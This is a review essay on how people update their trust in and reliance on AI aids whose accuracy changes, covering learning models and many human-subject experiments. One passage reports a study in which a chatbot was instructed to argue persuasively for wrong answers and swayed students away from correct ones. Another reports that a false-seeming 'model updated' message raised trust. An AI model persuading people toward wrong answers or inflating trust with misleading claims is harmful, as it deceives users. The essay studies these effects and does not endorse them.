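Relying on an AI without checking it causes the opposite problem, because the person doesn't see its errors. Suppose the clerk leaves whole batches of invoices unchecked and learns of an error only when a supplier complains, which happens for one error in five. If she counts all invoices without complaints as correct, an AI that is 90% accurate looks 98% accurate to her. When its accuracy falls to 50%, it looks 90% accurate. Her estimate will stay above both thresholds most of the time, whichever learning rule she uses and however many invoices she processes. With the delta rule, a chance run of complaints can push her estimate below the cautious threshold for a while.

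Checking a random sample would give her unbiased feedback, but slowly. If she checks one invoice in ten and uses the delta rule, she will have to process about 140 invoices to see the 14 outcomes that a risk-neutral person needs.

### Learning how fast things change

The best learning rate depends on how often accuracy changes. If the software company replaces its model every month, last month's record is weak evidence about the new one, and the clerk should give more weight to recent answers. She should treat a few errors as bad luck if the model has been the same for years. People can also learn from experience how often accuracy changes, which researchers call volatility.

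Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and which colour that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the stable phase first. The researchers fitted a delta rule to each person's choices and found higher learning rates in the volatile phase.

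The researchers compared these choices with a Bayesian model that estimates the chance of blue, how volatile that chance is, and how much the volatility varies. The model's learning rates were close to the participants', and it predicted their choices better than delta rules tuned to each person. Its estimates illustrate why the first change after a long stable period is hard to detect. After 120 stable trials, the model assigned a high probability to continued stability. When the chance of blue then fell to 20%, 15 further trials were not enough for the model to distinguish a real change from a run of luck. After another 25, its estimate had settled at the new chance, and it would have responded faster to the next change.

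The ideal response to a sudden change is to raise the learning rate for a while and then lower it again. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people adjusted their learning rates after changes. Their estimates correlated 0.96 with the best possible estimates when they tracked a changing quantity, but only 0.80 when they tracked a changing probability. An AI's accuracy is a probability, and a single right or wrong answer gives little information about it.

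People are worse at recognising noise than volatility. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose between two shapes with varying monetary wins and losses, and changed volatility and noise separately. People should learn faster when volatility is high and more slowly when noise is high. Participants did learn faster when volatility was high, but they showed no consistent response to noise, and when volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a Bayesian model that represented noise and volatility only coarsely. They concluded that people were mistaking noise for change.

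The tasks with rectangles and shapes did not involve an AI, but the same mistake could lead people to abandon a good AI after a chance run of errors.

### How people update their estimates of an AI

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of learning rules for automation. It reanalyses experiments in which 240 people classified ships with an automated aid whose accuracy changed without warning. After each case, participants gave the probability that the aid's next answer would be right. The paper fits eight models to each person's answers. For 83% of people, one of the eight was clearly the best. Among those people, Beta-Bernoulli updating was the best model for between 0% and 9%, depending on the condition.

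A delta rule with two speeds did best overall, in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, the person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. She normally goes by the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a limit. In the group whose aid started at 90% accuracy, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average limit was 31 points. Suppose someone with these values starts with both estimates at 90%. One error lowers them to 87% and 59%. The gap is within the limit, so she says 87%. A second error lowers them to 85% and 38%. The gap now exceeds the limit, so she says 38%. If the next answer is right, the gap narrows to 25 points and she goes back to 85%.

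Someone who learns this way can seem to ignore one error and then overreact to a second. She may also go back to relying on an AI that has become less accurate, because her slow estimate has hardly changed. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 50% and she used only the slow estimate, she would take 13 cases to cross the cautious threshold and 46 to cross the risk-neutral one. These delays are longer than at a learning rate of 0.1 but much shorter than with a rule that never discounts old cases.

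A model with no learning fit best for 7% to 47% of the people Strickland and colleagues could classify, depending on the condition. The highest figure came from a group whose aid's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70% and later recovered.

#### Learning from good news and bad news

People may also learn at different rates from successes and failures. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model in which Guo and Yang adapted Beta-Bernoulli updating to allow for this, assuming that a failure affects trust more than a success does. The model predicted people's trust ratings better than two older models, although Guo and Yang also assumed that the automation's ability never changes.

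Unequal learning rates could cause lasting under-reliance even with full feedback. Suppose someone uses the delta rule but learns three times as fast from errors as from right answers. Her estimate of an AI whose accuracy stays at 90% will settle around 75%. If her threshold for relying on it is 77.5%, she will usually avoid this AI, and more experience won't correct her estimate.

Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that the direction of the imbalance depends on the AI. Each of their 200 participants completed 50 trials in which an AI judged which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence, and the participant said whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could not work out the answer themselves. The AI was right half the time throughout, so participants were learning to interpret its confidence, not to follow a changing accuracy.

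For one group the stated confidence was a sound guide. For others it was too high, too low, or reversed, so that higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. Li and Steyvers modelled each person's judgement as

log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence,

where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Participants in the model adjust both baseline trust and sensitivity with a delta rule, using separate learning rates for the AI's right and wrong answers.

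With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. Participants therefore learned more from the outcomes that revealed how the AI's confidence was misleading, whether the AI was wrong or right. (These rates apply to log-odds, so they are not comparable with the 0.1 in the worked example.)

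Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With reversed confidence, it rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group failed to reach 60% over the last 20 trials. Those people started with much the same belief as the others that high confidence is a good sign, but barely adjusted it when the AI was wrong. A change that contradicts what people assume about an AI may therefore be harder to learn than one that only makes the AI better or worse than expected, though this experiment had no change partway through.

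#### When reported beliefs do not move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI for three tasks in random order. The AI's accuracy changed with the task. It was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task. After each trial, they saw whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

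To work out how far each person's belief should have moved, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70%, and would go up to 73% or down to 63%, gives her starting belief the weight of nine past cases. By this standard, people moved their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They also carried beliefs over between tasks. Each extra 10 points of belief at the end of one task went with an extra 3 to 4 points at the start of the next.

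An average belief change of half the required size could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that people often don't move at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the belief changes were exactly zero. When the reported belief did change, it moved about 95% as far as the Bayesian calculation required. The 95% figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly, because it excludes the trials in which their belief didn't change and they may have failed to learn.

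A participant can also learn from a trial without changing the estimate she reports. Suppose her starting belief is worth ten past cases and, after four trials, she puts the AI's accuracy at 80%. Another right answer from the AI should raise her estimate by only 1.3 points. If she answers in steps of five, she will report 80% again, even though her belief has changed by the right amount. A wrong answer should lower her estimate by 5.3 points, and she will report 75%. The data fit this account to some extent, because reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. But people may also have grown tired of moving the slider or ignored the feedback, and the reports alone can't separate these explanations.

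A model with no change fitted about a third of the participant-task records better than any of the learning models did. Participants whose reports of the AI's accuracy never changed over the 30 trials were no closer to its true accuracy at the end of a task than at the beginning, with an average error of 29.5 points. The others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. This comparison can't show that the first group had stopped learning, because it relies on the same unchanging reports. Participants' behavior would be better evidence, since someone who keeps saying 70% but stops delegating to the AI has learned something.

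Psychologists have a similar dispute about how people estimate a changing probability when no AI is involved. People's estimates often stay the same for many trials and then jump. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, found that this accurate, stepwise updating depends on what people know about the task beforehand and on how they give their answers. In some versions, people answered with a slider that took more effort to move than to leave alone (Psychonomic Society, *Probability estimation*). But the psychologist Charles Gallistel argued in a 2013 talk at Rutgers University that a reluctance to report small changes cannot explain the sizes of the jumps and the waits between them. If he is right, some people keep one estimate until they decide it is wrong, and a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy could go unnoticed for a long time.

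The experiment with three tasks measured trust propensity but not risk propensity, so it cannot test whether cautious people leave a failing AI sooner. People with higher trust propensity started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, but trust propensity did not predict whose reported estimates would stay flat. Participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one even when they chose to work alone, which removes the conditions for the hot stove effect. With less feedback, people fall back on rules of thumb that can lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, according to a 2021 study by Lu and Yin that Biswas and colleagues cite.

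## Experiments in which the AI gets better or worse

The learning studies mostly asked people how accurate they thought an AI was. In other experiments, researchers raised or lowered the AI's accuracy and measured how much people trusted it and what they did with its advice. Trust and behaviour often changed separately, and sometimes only one of them changed.

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reports an early experiment in which people did robot-handling tasks that were too demanding without the robot's autonomous mode. The researchers made that mode unreliable for a while at different points. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, and when and how often they switched modes. But in a regression on features of the robot, the person and the task, trust depended more on people's own actions than on how well the robot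 performed. Among the personal factors, the researchers highlighted those actions rather than attitude to risk.

### An aid that improved while trust in it fell

The most direct tests come from Dalhousie University in Canada, where researchers made the same automated aid become more accurate for some people and less accurate for others. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), 98 people played a geologist testing soil. On each of 300 trials, they saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and said which colour was more common. The ratio was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. The aid gave its answer before the pattern appeared. For 53 people its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, by ten points every 50 trials, and for the other 45 it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between sites, but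 they never found out which answers were right. Every ten trials they rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system" on a scale from 0 to 100.

Trust fell in both groups. When the aid got worse, trust held up for a while and then dropped. When the aid got better, trust declined steadily and did not recover even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes.

Rittenberg and colleagues suspected that starting at 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, had permanently put people off the aid. They gave 49 new participants an aid that started at 70%, reached 100% after 150 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first 200 trials and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that an aid should be about 70% accurate before people start to use it.

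The evidence for that figure is weak. The two improving groups were recruited separately. In the first 50 trials, the later group trusted its 70% accurate aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% accurate one, so the later group's trust had more room to rise.

People with the better aid also made poor use of it. In the last 150 trials the aid was always right, but they scored between 80% and 85%. Every mistake was a rejection of correct advice, so their under-reliance rate was 15% to 20%, even after their trust had risen and settled.

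Without feedback, the main clue to the aid's accuracy is how often it agrees with you. Suppose a participant would be right 70% of the time alone, and her errors are independent of the aid's. If the aid's accuracy is p, they agree on a share

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

of the trials. When the aid goes from 50% to 100% accurate, agreement rises only from 50% to 70%. If she blames the aid for every disagreement, a perfect aid looks 70% accurate to her. To someone who would be right only 60% of the time alone, it looks 60% accurate. People who are better at the task get a clearer signal, which may be why trust followed accuracy more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability. Weak evidence of this kind could explain why trust barely rose, but not why it kept falling.

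### Reliance that moved while trust stayed the same

Rittenberg and colleagues saw people's scores rise and fall with the aid's accuracy, and inferred that people were using its advice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment with a more direct measure of reliance. Participants gave their own answer, saw the aid's, then gave a final answer. The researchers counted how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from theirs. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, after excluding those whose own answers were right less than 56.7% of the time.

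Trust did not change in either group. Switching followed accuracy weakly, rising by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials when the aid improved and falling by about three when it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Over the whole experiment, accuracy changed by 50 points and switching by only 10 to 15.

Even that change does not prove that anyone noticed the aid getting better or worse. The participant who is right 70% of the time alone is right in 70% of her disagreements with an aid that is 50% accurate, but wrong in all her disagreements with a perfect aid. People tend to be less sure of themselves when they are wrong, so she might switch to the aid's answer in 30% of the disagreements where she was right and 45% of those where she was wrong. Her overall switching rate would then rise from about 35% to 45% as the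 aid improved, although she had not changed how she treated it. Holland and colleagues' measure combined both kinds of disagreement, so it could not separate this effect from learning.

Final scores are weaker evidence still. If a person is right with probability a alone, and switches in a fixed share s of disagreements whether or not she was right, her final accuracy is

a + s × (p − a).

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own and follows the aid 40% of the time, whatever its accuracy. Her score rises from 62% to 82% as the aid's accuracy goes from 50% to 100%, even if she has learned nothing about the aid. Rittenberg and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of reliance. They were right that it shows some reliance, since her score would not rise if she never followed the aid, but it does not show that people adjusted their reliance to the aid's accuracy.

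Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then told 80 participants the correct answer after every trial, expecting this feedback to help trust follow accuracy. But trust stayed flat in both groups. It was higher throughout in the group whose aid started out perfect, even at the end, when that aid was right only half the time. The statistical test for this difference seems to treat repeated answers from the same people as independent, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

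Slow learning can't explain the flat ratings. Within 50 trials, someone with a learning rate of 0.1 would cover 99% of a ten-point change in accuracy, and even a rate of 0.03 would cover 78%. Scores again followed the aid's accuracy, and more steeply in the group whose aid started out perfect. The steepness is s in the formula above, the share of disagreements in which people follow the aid, so the group with more trust seems to have relied on the aid more, and it kept doing so as the aid got worse. Holland and Neyedli call this complacency. If they are right, trust settled early and affected reliance, but neither responded much to later changes in accuracy.

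### Why ratings and behaviour differ

The question people were asked may partly explain this. When Strickland and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that an aid's next answer would be right, most people's estimates changed with experience. The statement "I can trust the automated detection system" is vaguer. Someone might agree with it because the aid is useful on balance, or because nothing terrible has happened, and so have no reason to change their answer when accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

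A single question may also miss changes in trust. *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures while 228 people made stock-market investments with a simulated AI: a single question, a longer questionnaire and a trust game, which infers trust from what a person does with money. Only the questionnaire picked up changes in trust, while the trust game picked up changes in reliance. Holland and colleagues might therefore have found a change in trust if they had used a full questionnaire. But Rittenberg and colleagues used practically the same single question and found that trust fell in two groups and rose in a third, so the question can detect change, at least when the change is large enough.

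Another difference between the two experiments is that Rittenberg's participants saw the advice before the pattern, while Holland's saw it after committing to an answer. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may lead people to judge the advice against their own performance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of AI advice differ in when they show the advice and how they measure trust. The timing of the advice is only one possible cause of the different results, because Rittenberg recruited mostly students and Holland recruited online workers.

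Asking people about trust could itself change their behaviour. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) examines whether filling in a trust questionnaire affects how much people then depend on an AI. The Dalhousie researchers asked each participant about trust about 30 times, and being asked so often may make participants watch the aid more closely.

Ratings and behaviour may also differ even when both are measured perfectly, because reliance should depend on the alternative as well as on the AI. If the clerk gets tired, or the invoices get harder for her but not for the AI, she has good reason to rely on it more without trusting it more.

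### Early errors and late errors

In Holland and colleagues' experiment, reliance changed slightly while trust stayed the same. In Patricia Kahr's work at Eindhoven University of Technology, trust changed after some errors while reliance did not. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI performed well overall. The researchers varied only whether its errors came early or late, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a lasting change in accuracy.

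Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors and also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional mistake. Beta-Bernoulli updating would produce the same tolerance, which is a weakness if a late error is the start of a decline in the system's accuracy.

In one experiment from Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), participants planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks with an AI whose performance changed. Across the studies in the thesis, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. People also became more tolerant of errors as they got used to a system, and Kahr warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

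People may form these early impressions from very little evidence. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) used virtual reality to test whether people could detect changes in a simulated robot's reliability. Participants judged the robot before they had seen enough of its successes and failures to be confident.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that when people report less trust, their reliance doesn't consistently fall by as much. This agrees with Kahr's result for late errors, but the evidence is limited because only one of the six studies deliberately introduced AI errors and then measured what people did.

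An employer who relies on a staff survey could miss the problem. If clerks report less trust in the invoice AI after a bad week, the employer may assume they are now checking its work, when they are still following it as before.

### Recovery after a bad spell

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied whether people believe an AI has improved after it has got worse. In their experiment, 300 people worked with a simulated AI that named shapes or animals. Its accuracy was 80% for the first ten pictures, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a triangle or a cat. The rest showed obscure animals or invented shapes, such as the "Pyrangle", so participants couldn't tell whether the AI had named them correctly. Participants received no feedback.

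People judged the AI's names for unfamiliar pictures by how well it named familiar ones, which they could check. The odds that they accepted its name for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly rather than incorrectly. Someone who would accept half of the AI's names after an error would accept about 62% after a correct answer. This works well only if the AI is about equally good at both kinds of picture. For example, a clerk who judges an AI by its accuracy on simple invoices will be misled if it has become worse only at complicated ones.

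When accuracy fell by 60 percentage points, average trust fell by only about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly among people who received no message about the errors. Before the last ten pictures, other groups saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The update message was the most effective and took trust above its original level. The apology was the second most effective, and the denial was the least.

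The update message raised trust by about 0.7 points compared with no message, as much as the 60-point fall in accuracy had lowered it. Some of that effect is reasonable, since an old model's errors are weak evidence about its replacement. But the new model was no better than the original, so people had no reason to trust it more than the original. The AI's accuracy returned to 80% in every group, so the experiment can't show how long people would have believed the announcement if it had been false.

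Pareek and colleagues also found that people with a higher propensity to trust automation trusted the AI more in the first phase. After the errors, people's earlier trust in this AI predicted their ratings, but their propensity did not. In the last phase, propensity predicted trust again for animals but not for shapes.

### A few confident mistakes and what people will bet

Many AI systems state how confident they are, and they can lose people's trust by being confident and wrong. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned the truth and won or lost the amount they had bet. The questions had fictional premises,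 so nobody could look up the answers.

In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. Another group saw ten questions like this, then five on which the AI was wrong but stated a confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more like the first ten. The errors had a lasting effect. Afterwards, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 89%. Five answers that were right but stated with low confidence did less damage.

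The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by half a cent, which could have been chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven and nine did not lower them any further. Mistrust in one subject also carried over to another. When all the confident errors were in either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents in that subject and by 0.5 cents in the other.

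By the last 20 questions of this second experiment, people who had seen the AI make five confident errors had learned again when to believe it. They judged 90% of its answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group. But they still bet less on it, 5.3 cents compared with the control group's 6.8.

Either lower confidence or greater caution could explain the smaller bets, because people who are equally confident can bet different amounts. Suppose three participants each think there is a 70% chance that they have judged the AI's answer correctly. The first is risk-neutral and should bet the full 10 cents, because every cent she stakes earns 0.4 cents on average. The other two are risk-averse and treat each bet as if they had only 10 cents. The second participant's utility is the square root of the money she ends up with, so her best bet is about 7 cents. The third participant's utility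 is the logarithm of that money, which makes her more cautious, and her best bet is 4 cents.

The person with square-root utility would cut her bet from 7 cents to 5 if her belief fell from 70% to 63%. She would make the same cut if her belief stayed at 70% but losing money had made her more cautious, as Sitkin and Pablo's account of past outcomes would predict. Her bet also depends on how well she thinks she can judge the AI's answers, since she wins whenever she correctly calls an answer right or wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not measure attitude to risk, but they note that gains and losses were equal in their game, and that people's dislike of losses might matter more where mistakes have serious consequences.

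The prices people will pay for an AI's help are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five, depending on the group, so the error rate differed between people but did not change over time. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

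If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, risk-neutral people would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, and people with square-root utility who judged each prize by itself would have bid about 40, 25 and 13. The actual bids differ much less between the groups than in either pattern, so ordinary risk aversion can't be the only reason they were low. Distorted probabilities would make the bids differ less. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, described earlier, gives about 36, 27 and 21 cents. Participants also had to write their own instructions to the tool, and some may have doubted that they could do it as well as the person in the demonstration. Bids can't separate these explanations either, but the lottery method described earlier would at least show what each person believed.

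### Assistants that are wrong every time

The AIs in most of these experiments could only give a short answer. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which might make its errors easier to spot or harder to resist. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

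In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half the time and 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Each student's last question was the one they had felt least sure about, which helps explain why even a consistently wrong assistant was so persuasive. A second experiment with 128 students left out the feedback, and the rates were nearly the same across the three groups, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

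The students in the second experiment followed the assistant equally often whether it was always right or always wrong, although they noticed some difference in accuracy. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant was wrong, they gave 3.0 to the one that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong.

A third experiment randomly assigned feedback to 420 students and made them much harder to mislead on the last question. Each student had already answered that question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint about which answer was correct. The table shows the share of students who abandoned their correct answer.

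| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

For students in the left-hand column, the assistant was perfect until the last question, when it failed for the first time. With feedback, two thirds of those who talked to it followed its wrong answer. Deferring to it was not foolish, since they had good evidence that it was reliable, but the result shows how vulnerable people are when an AI with an excellent record gets worse. In the right-hand column, feedback cut the share who followed a consistently wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, whether or not students talked to it.

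Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the first question and reduced their reliance only when they saw evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gradually come to trust the assistant. In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

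Feedback made a large difference in Jones and colleagues' experiment but had no effect on trust in Holland and Neyedli's. Jones and colleagues' students saw an assistant that was always right or always wrong, on questions about which they had strong opinions, whereas the accuracy of the aid in the colour task changed in ten-point steps. Jones and colleagues also recorded which answer people chose, while Holland and Neyedli asked about trust. An extreme record is much easier to learn than a gradual decline, so the students' success with feedback is weak evidence that they would notice an AI's accuracy falling from 90% to 70%.

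### What these experiments leave open about attitude to risk

The Dalhousie experiments, the studies by Pareek and colleagues and by Dhuliawala and colleagues, and the diagram experiment did not measure participants' attitude to risk. Jones and colleagues used a scale of susceptibility to persuasion. They single out need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, which was associated with resisting the assistant.

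In most of these tasks, attitude to risk had little scope to affect behaviour anyway. In the colour task, a correct answer counted the same whether it came from the participant or the aid, which takes attitude to risk out of the reliance threshold. Pareek's participants received the same $4 however many pictures they got right. (The effects of raising the cost of an error are a separate line of research.)

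The betting game and the diagram experiment did give participants a safe option, because they could bet or bid nothing. The earlier prediction, that risk-tolerant people are late to stop relying on a failing AI and cautious people are late to return to one that has improved, requires such an option. Only the betting game changed the AI's accuracy partway through. Researchers could use it to test the prediction by measuring each participant's attitude to risk beforehand and replacing the five confident errors with a lasting fall in accuracy for some people and a lasting rise for others.

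## Experiments that change what an error costs

In most of the experiments on changing accuracy, a wrong answer had little or no consequence for participants. Other researchers have varied the consequences, using fines, frightening stories and situations that look dangerous, to test whether people trust an automated system less when they have more to lose, and whether they then use it less or check it more. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person whose trust stays the same should be less likely to act on it when the perceived risk grows. Because these experiments change the situation, they bear on risk perception, not on lasting differences between cautious and bold people.

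### A drive in sunshine and a drive in heavy rain

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself along a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes over the same 33 km. The first, low-risk drive had sunny weather and highly reliable automation. The second, high-risk drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on how this drive went, though everyone received the full amount. In the third drive, the automation failed twice, swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers had both failures early in the drive and half had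 them late.

Eight times per drive, the researchers asked the driver over an intercom to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the driver was looking.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

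Trust and reliance fell together, which often did not happen in the experiments that changed accuracy. Ebinger and colleagues concluded that drivers respond appropriately to risk.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because the swerves changed the automation's behaviour as well as the stakes. A driver who sees the car drift towards the next lane has learned something about its ability, and would have reason to trust it less even on a dry road with no money involved. Drivers rated their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so half the ratings in the high-risk drive came just after a swerve. Drivers took control two more times on average in a drive with four swerves, and grabbing the wheel at every other swerve would account for the whole increase.

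Everyone also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues defend this order on the grounds that people tend to trust automation more as they use it, which should have raised trust in the second drive and worked against their hypothesis. But the researchers had also told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so anyone who believed this had little reason to carry trust over from the first version and good reason to judge the second by its swerves. Some drivers may also have tired of the videos. The paper reports no rating of perceived risk, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the rain, the money or the swerves.

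In the third drive, trust dropped right after the first failure. It was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully over the following ratings. Drivers watched the road more during the failures but went back to their videos as quickly as they had left them.

The timing of the failures made no significant difference. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. But with only 20 drivers in each group, the estimate of the difference is imprecise. The results are compatible with a late failure lowering trust by up to 19 percentage points more than an early one, or up to 12 points less.

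### One bad mistake, early or late

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, did find an effect of timing. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. It made at most one mistake, always a false alarm. The mistake was severe or mild, as judged beforehand by 117 other people, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a five-point scale.

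Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe groups and 3.27 in the mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. The AI got 13 of 14 images right in every group that saw a mistake, so accuracy can't explain the difference. In Mayer and colleagues' scheme, the size of the harm is part of perceived risk and should not affect trust, but people don't seem to separate the two when they rate trust. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The overall effect of severity was small. The test statistic in the paper implies that severity explains about 1% of the variation in trust once the other factors are set aside, not the 4% the paper reports.

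The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about timing. Ebinger and colleagues measured how much trust fell from just before a failure to just after it. Freel and colleagues measured how much trust was left at the end, when people who saw the mistake first had had 13 correct images in which to recover and people who saw it last had had none. Under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a mistake on the last of 14 images has a weight of 10% in the final estimate, while one on the first image has a weight of 2.5%. The same people could therefore produce both results if each mistake lowered trust equally when it happened and the effect then faded.

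Freel and colleagues also concluded that late, severe mistakes destroy trust in the military setting but not in content moderation. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake at the end left trust 0.85 points lower in the military groups and 0.55 points lower in the moderation groups. Only the military difference was statistically significant, but with only about 23 people per group, the gap between the two differences could easily be chance. The setting had no significant effect on trust overall.

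### Larger penalties and reliance on advice

Because imagining a military disaster is different from losing money, several researchers have fined people for wrong answers and observed how they used an AI's advice. Under the reliance threshold described earlier, a larger fine gives people no reason to prefer their own judgment or the AI's if the fine is the same whoever makes the mistake. It does give them more reason to find out which is better.

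Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, had 360 people classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. A right answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other. For each of 20 mushrooms, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. The larger penalty did not significantly change how often they used the AI. Across both groups, people handed over only 35% of the decisions, though they were wrong on 45% of the mushrooms they classified themselves and the AI was wrong on about 20%. If the AI would have done equally well on the mushrooms they classified themselves, this under-reliance lost them an average of about 6 points per mushroom with the small penalty and 10 with the large one.

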